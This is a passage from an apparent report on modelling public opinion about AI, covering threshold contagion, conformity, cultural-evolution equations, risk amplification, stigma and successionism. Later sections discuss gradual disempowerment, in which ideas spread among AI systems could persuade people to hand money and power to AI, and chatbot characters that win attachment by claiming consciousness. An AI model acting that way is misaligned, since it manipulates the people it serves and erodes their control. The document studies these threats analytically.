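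A little unpredictability in individuals therefore made the group more predictable, and the effect grew with group size. Macy and Evtushenko also found that chance could start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first. These findings weaken the most alarming reading of Granovetter's result, that one person can decide whether a national movement happens. His result seems more relevant to a planning meeting of 40 people than to opinion across a country.

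How views spread also depends on whom each person can see. In a simple contagion, one contact is enough to pass something on, as with a virus or a piece of news. In a complex contagion, people need to see several others act before they do. If only one friendship links two towns, news that an AI system has caused a blackout can still pass from the first to the second. A boycott can't spread that way if people join only after two of their friends have, because nobody in the second town has two friends in the first. A simulation that uses simple contagion for both alarm about AI and organised resistance to it will probably make the resistance spread too fast.

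### Hidden preferences

Public behaviour can also change abruptly when private views have hardly changed. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people often misrepresent what they want when honesty could hurt them, which he called preference falsification. Each person compares the discomfort of pretending with the harm they expect from speaking out, which falls as more people speak. Macy and Evtushenko list preference falsification among the explanations researchers have offered for the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union, both of which surprised almost everyone.

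Suppose ten programmers work at a firm whose managers are enthusiastic about AI, and eight privately want limits on its use. Each of the eight has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must speak up before they will. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Only the programmer with a threshold of 0 speaks up, so the managers conclude that nobody else wants limits. Then an AI tool deletes a week of somebody's work, and that person's threshold drops from 2 to 1. By the end of the month all eight have spoken, even though the number who want limits hasn't changed.

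There may be little hidden concern about AI at the national level, because roughly two thirds to three quarters of Americans already tell pollsters that they want more regulation of it. Hidden preferences are more plausible inside organisations where people are penalised for objecting to AI, such as a technology company or a party whose leaders favour the industry. A simulation could give each person a private attitude and a separate public position, and use the private one to answer anonymous surveys.

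### Committed minorities

The best-known experiment on tipping points appears in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), by Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, the computer paired people at random, showed each pair a photograph of a face, and asked both members to suggest a name for it. Pairs earned money if the names they suggested matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on a name.

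The researchers then brought in confederates who always used a different name. The confederates' share ranged from about 15% to about 35% across groups. The old name survived until they made up roughly a quarter of the group, at which point most of the other members switched.

The experiment is weak evidence that a determined 25% of the public could turn a country against AI, because the players had no reason to prefer one name to another and were paid to match their partners. People have their own reasons for their views on AI, such as a job at risk or an illness that AI might help to cure, and nobody pays them to agree with their neighbours. The confederates also faced no organised opposition. In real politics, a committed minority that wants AI restricted would face another committed minority that has money and opposes restrictions.

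Current surveys don't show a tipping point at 25% either. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, yet AI remained a low priority for nearly all of them. Holding a belief is a much weaker commitment than repeating it in every encounter and never giving way, as the confederates did.

The result may carry over better to conventions about AI, where people mainly want to do what others do. Examples include whether colleagues disclose that a chatbot drafted an email and whether parents at a school treat AI homework help as cheating. A modeller could reasonably use a tipping point for such conventions, but the 25% figure comes from one game and would need to be measured again.

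### When some of the people are AI agents

Threshold models usually assume that everyone deciding whether to join is human. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which a few bots behaving at random helped groups of people coordinate, so even simple machines can affect the outcome. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents run by language models have the same thresholds as people.

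Feng and colleagues took two experiments that three of them had already run with human participants. In one, 277 people chose among policies on capturing carbon emissions, and in the other, 284 people chose among messaging apps. Each option came with a list of features and the percentage of the person's peers or friends who already supported or used it. The team then gave similar choices to five language models. Each time, they told the model to answer as one of the original participants and gave it that person's age, sex, education and income, as well as their politics in the policy experiment.

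They worked out each person's threshold from the choices they made:

τ = (*U*₀ − *U*ₐ) / γ

*U*₀ is how much the person values staying as they are, *U*ₐ is how much they value the option for its own features, and γ is how strongly other people's behaviour sways them. Someone with *U*₀ = 1, *U*ₐ = 0.6 and γ = 0.8 has a threshold of 0.5 and adopts the option once half their contacts have. If γ doubles, the threshold falls to 0.25.

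All five models had lower thresholds than the human participants in both experiments. When people chose a policy, peer support accounted for 13% of the total importance of all features. The figure was 51% for agents run by GPT-3.5 and between 24% and 32% for those run by DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini. It was 12% for agents run by GPT-5 mini, slightly lower than for people, but those agents still responded more strongly than people did to each additional supporter.

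Feng and colleagues then ran 155,520 simulations on maps of friendships in 18 American school communities, varying the share of people replaced by AI agents from none to all. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20% of a network and 1% of its members supported a policy at the start, the policy ended up with 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network. A new messaging app gained 2.22 times as many users. The policy result is the closer comparison for opinion about AI, and it is a fairly small effect.

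The simulations assume that people give an AI agent's endorsement the same weight as a friend's, and the effect would shrink if real people discounted it. The networks also stay fixed, and the friendships date from 1994–95. The models Feng and colleagues tested are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, and they warn that thresholds may change with new versions. They tested how support for something new spreads, so the study doesn't show whether AI agents would make hostility to AI spread faster.

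If citizens simulated by language models are too easily swayed by one another, a view will spread further in the simulation than it would among real people, even if each citizen's first answer is realistic.

### The fall and return of concern

In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%, stayed there for a year, then rose to 39%. A modeller can compare the models with this series by counting a simulated person as answering "more harm" if their view is above 0.5.

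In the averaging example, two of the five people (40%) start above 0.5, and by the fifth round nobody is above it. Concern has disappeared without any good news about AI, because Dev and Eva moved towards the middle. Averaging can therefore produce a fall, but in this example each person keeps moving towards the average from the same side, and the number above 0.5 never recovers.

More complicated weights could produce one temporary reversal. But *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* shows that, with fixed weights and no outside input, the lowest view in the group can never fall and the highest can never rise. The group therefore can't become more worried than its most worried member was at the start, and once everyone agrees, their views stop changing.

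Averaging has an even harder time explaining why age groups swapped places. In the Pew series, people under 30 were less concerned than those aged 50 to 64 in 2023 but more concerned by 2026. Suppose these two groups influence only each other, with the younger group giving the older group's view a weight of *a* and the older group giving the younger group's view a weight of *b*. Each round multiplies the gap between them by (1 − *a* − *b*). The gap can shrink to nothing, but it changes sign only if *a* + *b* is greater than 1, meaning that the groups together give each other's views more weight than their own. It seems much likelier that something other than their influence on each other affected them differently, such as young people's fears about jobs.

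A model with anchors explains the fall in concern better, because people return to what they thought before. Suppose the arrival of ChatGPT had raised everyone's current view by 0.2 but left their anchors unchanged. If anchors have a weight of one third, 0.13 of that rise would remain after one round, 0.09 after two and 0.06 after three. The rise in 2026 would then need a second push, and the model can't predict when one will come.

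Bounded confidence without outside input fails for the same reason as averaging: the camps stop moving once they have formed. Granovetter's basic model fails because nobody who has joined ever leaves, so participation can't fall. Macy and Evtushenko's model lets people drop out again, and a model of concern about AI would have to do the same.

Social influence can therefore explain how far a change in concern spreads and how long it lasts, but something else has to start it. A modeller who leaves out events and news can still fit the Gallup series by adjusting the weights every year, but that only redescribes the series without explaining why it changed.

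### Fitting the models to data

Critics have long objected that researchers in this field publish many models but rarely check them against real opinions. One obstacle is limited data. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) notes that researchers typically have only a few answers from each person, and that these may be yes or no when the model needs a number on a continuous scale. Its method tests whether such answers are compatible with Friedkin and Johnsen's model, a more modest aim than measuring everyone's weights and anchors.

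The clearest test so far gives discouraging results. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, examined both bounded-confidence models, a model that researchers had derived from experiments, and one that combines several psychological effects, including conformity and intolerance. They adjusted each model to the early years of a series of surveys, then had it predict each later survey from the one before. As a baseline they used a forecast that nothing would change:

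*V* = 1 − (the model's error) / (the error of the no-change forecast)

A perfect model has a *V* of 1, and a model that does no better than assuming no change has a *V* of 0. The error measures how far people's answers would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If the total error is 0.40 for the no-change forecast and 0.38 for the model, *V* is only 0.05.

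Moor-Smith and Carpentras first tested the procedure on artificial data produced by the models. It recovered the right behaviour for three of the four models, provided that opinions had moved enough and there wasn't too much noise. They then picked six series with plenty of movement from the European Social Survey, which has questioned people in many countries about every two years since 2002. The six included British attitudes to immigration, Finnish satisfaction with democracy and Hungarian trust in other people.

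No model consistently beat the no-change forecast. For most of them, the best fit came from settings in which people barely influenced each other, such as an ε close to zero, so opinions hardly changed.

The test disadvantaged models with a lot of built-in randomness. The model with several psychological effects did worse than the no-change forecast in 72% of runs on its own artificial data, even with the correct settings. The European survey also interviews different people each time, so it can't show who influenced whom. Each model's only input was the previous distribution of opinion, so it had no information about events such as an election or a refugee crisis. The results are consistent with people influencing one another a good deal while events cause most of the change between surveys. But they do rule out using any of these four models unmodified to forecast attitudes to AI.

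Other researchers have begun to measure changes of opinion directly. *D-MODD* (2026) uses data from a large online social network to estimate how likely users are to change their opinion, given the one they currently hold. From this it derives which way people at each point on the opinion scale tend to move and how much their movement varies at random, so the rule for how opinions change comes from observation rather than assumption. But the opinions are inferred from online behaviour, and people who post about a subject may not change their minds the way other people do.

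Thresholds may be easier to measure than weights, because researchers can vary how many others have joined and watch what people choose. Feng and colleagues report that their method, which comes from the earlier study of human participants, recovered known thresholds from artificial data and predicted choices not used in the fitting. But those choices were made in a questionnaire, and someone who says they would switch apps once half their friends had may not switch in practice.

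Survey series on AI are still too short to settle much about these models. Pew's national figures from 2021 to 2026 contain five year-to-year changes. A forecast of no change each year would have missed by 19 points in total, 14 of them between 2022 and 2023. Any model can look good by getting that one change right, and a model with an anchor, a confidence bound and a few weights has about as many adjustable parameters as there are changes to explain. Surveys that re-interview the same people every few months, and ask what their friends and colleagues think about AI, would test these models much better than another decade of national figures.

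## Which ideas about AI get copied: cultural evolution

The models of social influence described so far move people along a scale that the modeller fixes in advance. Ana can shift from 0.10 to 0.48 on restricting AI, but she can't learn an argument that nobody in her group has heard. New arguments matter in a simulation that runs for years, because someone with no interest in chatbots may still turn against AI on hearing that a data centre will raise their electricity bill.

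In models of cultural evolution, the modeller lists the competing ideas, records the share of people who hold each one, and works out which ideas spread and which decline. A new idea starts with one holder and may or may not spread. These models treat holding an idea as a yes or no, so they miss the difference between mild and fierce support that a scale from 0 to 1 records.

### Why some ideas spread further than others

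A transmission bias is a systematic tendency to copy some ideas or people more than others. With content bias, people copy an idea because of features of the idea itself. For example, a story about a robot surgeon that killed a patient is easier to remember and more tempting to repeat than a table of surgical error rates.

With prestige bias, people copy those whom others admire. A warning about AI from a famous scientist or actor can spread among people who never look at the reasons for it. If that person later changes their mind, the warning loses the benefit of their prestige, even though its content is the same.

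Conformist bias is a tendency to copy the majority more often than its size alone would explain. Suppose 60% of a town thinks AI does more harm than good. If newcomers each copied one resident at random, 60% of them would adopt that view, and its share would stay the same. If newcomers conformed, more than 60% would adopt it, and the majority would grow.

These biases can work against each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes laboratory chains in which minority ideas prevailed over majority ones because they fitted better with how people think. Whether that happens with a particular idea about AI depends on how strong each bias is. A short equation can state this relationship exactly.

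### The change in an idea's frequency

Let *p* be the share of people who hold an idea, and suppose that in each round everyone listens to one other person at random. The share of the population who lack the idea and hear it from a holder is (1 − *p*) × *p*. The share who hold it and hear from somebody without it is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is the same number. If people gave the idea up as readily as they took it up, gains and losses would cancel. Otherwise its frequency changes in one round by

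Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)[*B* + *D*(2*p* − 1)]

The bracket is the chance that a person who hears the idea adopts it, minus the chance that a holder who hears the alternative drops it. *B* is the idea's content advantage, to which a modeller can add the effect of prestige. *D* is the strength of conformity. Because 2*p* − 1 is negative while the idea is in the minority and positive once it has a majority, conformity first holds the idea back and later helps it.

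With *B* = 0.1 and *D* = 0.3, the bracket, 0.1 + 0.3(2*p* − 1), is zero at *p* = 1/3. The idea therefore spreads only if more than a third of people already hold it, even though it is more attractive than its rival.

| Share who hold the idea | Change in one round without conformity (*D* = 0) | Change in one round with conformity (*D* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.9 points | −1.3 points |
| 30% | +2.1 points | −0.4 points |
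| One third | +2.2 points | 0 |
| 40% | +2.4 points | +1.0 points |
| 60% | +2.4 points | +3.8 points |
| 90% | +0.9 points | +3.1 points |

Over ten rounds, an idea that starts at 30% falls to 23%, while one that starts at 40% climbs to 60%. In general, the barrier is (1 − *B*/*D*)/2. Doubling *B* to 0.2 lowers it to one sixth, and if *B* is larger than *D* there is no barrier, so a single holder can start the spread. The barrier resembles one of Granovetter's tipping points, but it comes from the balance between the idea's appeal and people's preference for agreeing with those around them, not from personal thresholds.

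"Those around them" matters because people conform to what they see, and hardly anyone sees the whole country. Suppose 10,000 people in a city of a million hold an idea. If they are spread evenly across the city, only 1% of the people anyone meets hold the idea, and it dies out. If 2,000 of them work in an industry that employs 5,000, 40% of the workers there hold the idea, and it spreads within the industry while it disappears elsewhere. A modeller who applies the equation to a national survey figure would miss this local spread.

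Like averaging, the equation can't reproduce the fall and recovery in Gallup's polls if *B* and *D* are fixed at modest values like these, because an idea's frequency then moves in one direction until it stops. But the people who told Gallup in 2023 that AI does more harm than good may not have had the same harm in mind as those who said so in 2026. One worry could have faded while a newer one, about jobs for instance, took its place. A follow-up question asking people what harm they are thinking of would help to test this explanation, and a model that tracks separate ideas could use the answers directly.

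### Copying or rebuilding

The equation assumes that an idea stays the same when it passes from one person to another. Researchers in cultural evolution disagree about how often that is true. Those who build selection models generally think people copy ideas accurately enough for differences in popularity to decide which ones last. Others, following the anthropologist Dan Sperber, think people mostly rebuild ideas from fragments, and in doing so shift them toward versions that come easily to the human mind. They call these versions cultural attractors.

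Suppose a story about AI can range from fully reassuring (0) to fully alarming (1), and that each person who retells it moves it a fifth of the way toward 0.8. A story that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.56 after one retelling and 0.77 after ten. One that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.74 after ten. The story becomes more alarming without anyone choosing an alarming version over a calmer one, and even if nobody had heard an alarming version before. Under pure selection, where people choose which stories to repeat but don't change them, the most alarming story can spread the most, but it can't become more alarming than it was.

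The classic evidence for rebuilding comes from Bartlett's experiments of the 1930s, in which British participants passed on a Native American story and gradually changed it to suit their own culture. Guilbeault and colleagues cite a newer experiment in which large groups invented categories for unfamiliar things. The groups ended up with similar category systems, though their members had started with very different ideas.

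People can copy a slogan, a recipe or a number exactly, but they probably reconstruct other ideas when they retell them. "Pause AI" will probably stay intact through a hundred retellings. An explanation of why a system might learn goals that its developers never intended will probably change, and listeners may well turn it into the plot of a film they have seen. Guilbeault and colleagues report that the meanings of concrete concepts change less over time than those of abstract ones, which would favour "AI took my job" over "misalignment".

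The dispute affects whether the barrier holds. Suppose *B* stays at 0.1 and *D* at 0.3, but copying includes some rebuilding, so that in each round 2% of the people without the idea arrive at it by reworking something else they heard. The idea now gets past one third from a starting point of zero, because the number of holders it loses to conformity in a round is never more than about 1.7% of the number of non-holders. This takes dozens of rounds, but it is certain to happen in this simulation, whereas one with perfect copying would rule it out.

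### How a message about risk changes as people pass it on

Two experiments followed news about a risk as it passed from person to person. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. They analysed up to ten people in each of 15 chains. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views, then talked about triclosan with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked with the third, and so on.

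The researchers split everything people said into 61 pieces of information and tracked each one. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces. Thirteen reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all of them distorted. People in the middle of the chain added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the start, and 87% was missing by the tenth position. People in one chain ended up talking about breastfeeding, and people in another about Greenpeace protests.

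The tone of the messages lasted better than the facts. Going by the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, about 24% of the negative statements and 11% of the positive ones were left by the tenth position, so a message that began evenly balanced would have become about two thirds negative. These results give some support to both sides of the copying dispute. Each chain settled on its own facts, with no common attractor, but the tone tended to move in the same direction across chains.

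Listeners took on part of the tone. If *α*₀ is how dangerous a person thought chemicals were beforehand, from 0 to 1, and *σ* is the negative share of the message, their view afterwards was roughly

*α* = *α*₀ + 0.45(*σ* − *α*₀)

Someone at 0.5 who hears a message that is 80% negative therefore moves to about 0.64. Their new view then influences the message they pass on. Speakers' views were fairly weakly correlated with how they changed the message (0.25), but the effect can build up over many conversations.

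Moussaïd and colleagues ran simulations to see how far messages would shift with repeated retelling. After 50 retellings, messages had become strongly negative or strongly positive, depending mainly on the group's initial opinion. Even a message that contradicted the group's view ended up reinforcing it. The effect was strongest when everyone in the chain started with the same opinion. So retelling doesn't always lead to alarm. The volunteers were already inclined to worry about chemicals, and a chain of people who trusted the industry should have produced growing reassurance.

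Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, compared a dreaded risk, nuclear power, with a milder one, food additives. Psychologists use "dread" for dangers that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. The 154 participants passed written messages along chains, seven for each topic. The first person in each chain read four documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. After the fifth person, every chain split into two branches. The sixth person received only the previous message in one branch, and also read the original documents in the other.

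Over the whole experiment, 74% of the statements about nuclear power were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear power chains but not along the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics, but their direct test found no significant difference in growth, so it is safer to conclude only that people wrote more negatively about nuclear power overall.

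Rereading the balanced documents cut the share of distorted statements in messages from 61% to 20%. It did not significantly reduce the negative share, which suggests that an official correction may make people better informed without reducing their fear. But that comparison used only seven nuclear messages in each branch, too few to rule out a useful effect.

People who already knew more about the subject changed their view of the risk less, and overall they wrote less negative messages.

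AI that escapes human control fits the description of a dreaded risk almost word for word, so simulated people who retell a news report about it should probably lose the details and keep the alarm. A biased résumé filter is less dreaded, and accounts of it may change less in retelling. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* (2026) tested the effect of media coverage directly, in an experiment on health advice from generative AI. Media content that stressed risks made AI seem more dangerous than content that stressed benefits, whichever type of model people were told about. However, the experiment measured only a single exposure and did not test retelling.

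Two features of the chain studies limit what a modeller can take from them. Only one of the participants in the triclosan study had heard of the chemical, whereas by now most people have used AI or know someone who has. Participants also had to pass on a message. Outside the laboratory, people can stay silent, and most news stories probably stop spreading after one or two retellings. This could explain how worry about AI fell between 2023 and 2024 even if people who talk about risk tend to make each other more anxious. A simulation therefore needs separate rules for whether people repeat a story and how it changes when they do. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a later study that used the same triclosan articles, found that stress weakened amplification. In the hours after a frightening accident, amplification may therefore be weaker than results from calm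 volunteers suggest.

### Will stigma spread?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that public disgust could slow AI more than even very strict regulation. He starts from the claim that people are ready to think of AI as evil, after two centuries of stories from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*. This is plausible but doesn't explain much, because the same films were around in 2021, when far fewer Americans were worried about AI.

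Miller's next premise is that AI will give people vivid reasons for outrage, mainly lost jobs, sexual uses such as fake pornography of real people, and violence by criminals or terrorists who misuse AI. Miller expected unemployment to provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043). Young Americans' growing fear for their jobs fits this part of the argument well.

The crucial step in Miller's argument is that disapproval turns into stigma. Miller argues that moral disgust spreads like a contagion from AI itself to everyone connected with it. Researchers would lose friends and partners, investors would sell their shares, and lawyers, landlords and chip suppliers would refuse to do business with AI companies. The companies would then run short of talent and money. Miller thinks AI researchers are especially vulnerable because they are used to admiration and can earn good salaries elsewhere.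 Laws would be easier to pass once the public had condemned the work, though the argument doesn't depend on them.

Surveys offer much less support for this step. They show widespread disapproval, but shunning somebody takes more than disapproval, and people find it awkward to shun the makers of a tool they use for homework or at the office. Miller's precedents, chemical weapons and human cloning, had few everyday users. Cannabis had many, and Miller mentions it as a case where stigma faded and legalisation followed.

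Stigma could also fail to influence the AI researchers it targets. They spend much of their time with other AI researchers and tend to conform to the views around them. If outsiders avoid them, they will spend even more time with each other. Some would leave the field, and those who stayed would be the ones who care least about outside opinion. Miller describes this happening in other controversial fields, such as intelligence research, where the people who remained became less sensitive to criticism.

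One reader who shared Miller's hopes for a backlash worried that it might come too late. The public may not realize that AI threatens nearly everyone's job until shortly before AI can do those jobs, and by then workers would have lost much of their power to resist.

The frequency equation shows how an accident might start the process. Suppose *p*, the share of people who think it shameful to work for an AI company, is 20%, *B* is 0.1 and *D* is 0.3. The stigma is below its barrier of one third, so it shrinks. An accident then doubles *B*, which lowers the barrier to one sixth. The stigma begins to spread, but it takes 16 rounds to pass the original barrier of one third. If the memory of the accident fades before then and *B* returns to 0.1, the stigma shrinks again. The kind of backlash Miller expects would probably need either a run of accidents or a slow, continuing harm such as unemployment.

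### Will people come to accept replacement?

Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by AI would be good, acceptable or inevitable. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit considers it false and dangerous, and also expects it to spread. The argument, which Kulveit sets out in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), deliberately leaves aside whether successionist claims are true and asks only why people might repeat them. It has four steps:

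1. Thinking about AI is painful. People who build it know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to see themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, or have always believed that technology makes life better.
2. Ideas that relieve this kind of tension have an advantage in spreading, whether or not they are true.
3. People constantly recombine old ideas, so somebody will hit on a combination that relieves it. Plenty of material is available, including contempt for human cruelty, the belief that AI systems deserve moral concern, the image of AI as humanity's children, and claims that history moves in only one direction.
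4. Some form of successionism will therefore catch on, first among people who work on AI or know those who do, because they feel the tension most.

The first step seems true of at least some developers, and the second is ordinary content bias. The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth, because many other ideas relieve the same tension and most are easier to accept. A developer can believe that the risk is small, or that it's better for careful people to build AI than for careless ones. Kulveit lists both and accepts that successionism is less common. Ordinary voters seem able to relieve the tension even more easily by thinking about something else, as most of those who expect AI to cause extinction apparently do.

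The same reasoning also applies to Kulveit's own side. People who campaign against AI can also see themselves as heroes and escape the discomfort of standing by. If relief from tension explains why successionism spreads, it may equally explain why opposition to AI spreads, in which case it doesn't predict which will spread more.

Kulveit's evidence is mainly quotations from well-known people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The quotations show that some influential people hold these ideas, but not that the ideas are becoming more common. Moravec was also writing about mind children in the 1980s, long before today's developers had reason to feel conflicted about their work.

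Most people would probably find successionism repellent, since they want their own children to inherit the world. That makes *B* negative for the general public. If *B* is −0.1 and *D* is 0.3, the barrier is two thirds, so the idea has almost no chance of spreading. Among developers who badly want relief, *B* might be 0.2. If they also conform less, with *D* at 0.15, there is no barrier and the idea can spread from one person. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same idea could spread through a few companies and not through the rest of the country.

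### What would tell the two predictions apart

Miller's argument is mainly about the public and Kulveit's is mainly about people close to AI development, so both could be right. The trends they describe could also reinforce each other. A commenter on Miller's essay proposed telling the public that some people who build AI would accept human extinction if a worthy successor took over, and Miller agreed that this ideology, successionism, would make a backlash more likely.

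The predictions conflict over what happens to AI developers who come to believe their work is dangerous. If Miller is right, shame and social pressure push them out, and companies have to pay their replacements more than other software firms pay similar people. If Kulveit is right, many stay and become more willing to accept that AI will replace humanity.

Researchers could test Kulveit's account by surveying the same few thousand people in AI companies and in comparable jobs elsewhere every six months. They would ask how dangerous respondents think AI is, how much that troubles them, whether they hide their work from friends, and whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. If the account is right, people who stay in their jobs will become distressed first and accept replacement later. If acceptance rises just as much among people who were never distressed, something else is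 spreading it, such as the prestige of those who already hold it. The survey would also have to follow people who leave. Otherwise, when worried people left, the remaining employees would seem to have changed their minds.

It is also quite possible that developers who become worried will stay, feel uneasy, and tell themselves that somebody worse would otherwise do the job. Modellers should allow for this third result before they give much weight to either stigma or successionism.

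To measure stigma, surveys of the general public would need different questions from the ones pollsters now ask. Asking people whether they would be ashamed if their child worked for an AI company would measure it more directly than asking whether AI does more harm than good.

### When AI systems write, spread and select ideas

The people in these models have so far copied only from other people, but AI systems now write and select some of what reaches real people. Guilbeault and colleagues call AI both a mirror of culture, because researchers use it to measure what people think, and an engine that changes culture.

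Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether a strategy discovered by a machine can persist among people after the machine is gone. They paid 1,155 participants to find routes through networks of linked nodes. Each route had ten moves, and each move gained or lost points. Always choosing the move with the highest immediate score earned at most 2,000 points. Accepting three losses of 50 at the start gave access to moves worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650.

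The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight first-generation players were machines trained on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which.

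None of the 195 people in the first generation found the better strategy. In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered it. In the populations where machines had taken part, 90% of the next generation chose a machine to learn from. The strategy died out in six of those 15 populations, but the other nine still used it in the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine play. Many players could explain the strategy in their own words.

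The result depends on a visible score. Across the experiment, 87% of learners chose the top scorer among the players on offer, which gave the better strategy an obvious advantage. In simulations, Brinkmann and colleagues found that the machines' influence faded when players couldn't easily tell who was doing well, or when the strategy was hard to pass on. Opinions about AI have no such score, so a modeller should be cautious about assuming that an AI system's political ideas would spread the way a winning strategy does. The closest thing to a score online is the number of likes and shares, which rewards attention and is a poor measure of an idea's quality.

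AI can also shift opinion without offering a better idea, simply by repeating one. Suppose a share *q* of what people hear comes from AI systems, which express a certain idea a fraction *a* of the time. People are equally willing to adopt the idea and to drop it, and change their minds with probability *s* when they hear the opposite view. The human conversations cancel out, as before, and what remains is

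Δ*p* = *sq*(*a* − *p*)

Public opinion moves toward whatever the AI systems repeat. If 20% of people hold the idea, AI systems express it 60% of the time, *q* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5, then 46% hold it after ten rounds. This calculation assumes that people give an AI system's words as much weight as a neighbour's, and it doesn't measure how persuasive chatbots are. If a few companies supply nearly all the systems, *a* will also be similar for everyone. The triclosan chains diverged because each group lost and added different details, so groups that keep consulting the same chatbot should diverge less.

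The value of *a* depends on the pressures that shape AI systems. Kulveit argues that companies train their assistants to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious, while unmoderated chatbot characters survive by getting people attached to them, which favours claims to be conscious and to deserve care. These pressures push *a* in opposite directions for ideas about the moral status of AI. When developers train new systems on what people have recently written, *a* also moves toward *p* while *p* moves toward *a*, and an odd claim can pass from people to AI systems and back. In Kulveit's example, Google's AI told people in 2024 to put glue on pizza, advice that came from an old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and other AI systems then cited the article when they recommended glue.

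Kulveit and several co-authors see a larger danger as part of what they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover. They argue that ideas have always needed living people to carry them, which limits how harmful a lasting idea can be. Their example is a prophecy that spread among the Xhosa people of southern Africa in 1856, which said their ancestors would return if they killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. They killed about 400,000 cattle, some 40,000 people starved, and the belief disappeared. If AI systems can store ideas, alter them and pass them to one another, the survival of an idea no longer depends on the welfare of the people who believe it. Ideas that persuade people to give money and power to AI could then flourish even if they harm those people.

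Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts the central point that culture has so far had to keep people alive and economically productive, and that AI could remove this limit. But Davidson thinks people would keep control because they would still own most of the wealth, choose what to read and watch, have a strong instinct to stay alive, and prefer AI systems that are good for them. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want, so wealth doesn't protect them from bad ideas. This is their main disagreement, and who is right may depend on the idea. Wealth probably protects people against the idea that they should die, but it's less clear that it protects them against the idea that they should leave their money to a chatbot they love.

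Other critics have questioned the mechanism. One objection is that the Xhosa survived as a people and now number in the millions, so the prophecy may have died out because it visibly failed. Successionism can't fail in that way because it promises nothing by a set date. Another objection is that the ideas AI systems are most likely to pass on to each other might be strange ones that suit AI systems but don't appeal to people. A third is that pro-human groups might need only a small share of the money to make material that is about as engaging as possible, in which case being outspent a hundred to one wouldn't matter much.

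Ideas can evolve among AI systems only if one system's output reaches another, which is the debate's most useful point for a modeller. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time may persuade that person of something harmful, but the idea goes no further unless the person spreads it. Output can reach other systems through shared training data, messages between AI agents, and AI-written web pages that other systems read. A simulation should represent these routes explicitly and let the modeller switch them off to see how much the result depends on them.

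Some researchers think this picture gives AI systems too large a role. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare them with earlier inventions that changed how people share what they know. They note that some of these inventions had profound effects and others, perhaps including Wikipedia, had limited ones. They argue that this history is a better guide than speculation about superintelligent agents. A modeller who agreed would treat AI as a new channel between people, with its own distortions, and leave out ideas that evolve among machines. That seems reasonable for a simulation of the next year or two, but it becomes harder to defend the more AI agents write for each other.

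A modeller who uses a language model to measure public opinion is using the same kind of system that now helps to shape it. Guilbeault and colleagues compare this to the uncertainty principle in physics, and argue that the more precisely such tools describe a culture, the less reliably they forecast its direction. The comparison is loose, and nobody has established the trade-off as a law. But a model trained on what people wrote in 2024 can describe that year's ideas very well and still contain nothing about an idea that an AI system and its users will come up with in 2028.

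## Events, news, party cues and AI systems as sources of opinion

News of an accident, a speech by a party leader or a conversation with a chatbot can turn a person against AI even if none of their friends or colleagues have changed their minds. Each of these influences can reach millions of people in the same week. A simulation needs estimates of how far they move opinion and how much of the change remains a year later.

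### Shock and decay

In the simplest model of an event, concern jumps when the event happens and then fades back to where it started:

*C*(*t*) = *B* + *J*₁*e*^(−λ(*t* − *t*₁)) + *J*₂*e*^(−λ(*t* − *t*₂)) + …

*C* is the share of people who are concerned at time *t*, and *B* is the baseline. *J*₁ is the jump from the first event, which happens at time *t*₁ and adds nothing to *C* before then. Each jump fades at the decay rate λ, so its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its size, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. A decay rate of 0.23 per month gives a half-life of three months.

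For example, concern might start at a baseline of 40%, with a blackout raising it by 12 points and a smaller accident six months later raising it by 8.

| Month | Left of the first jump | Left of the second jump | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | – | 52% |
| 3 | 6 | – | 46% |
| 6, before the second accident | 3 | – | 43% |
| 6, after the second accident | 3 | 8 | 51% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 4 | 45.5% |
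| 12 | 0.8 | 2 | 42.8% |

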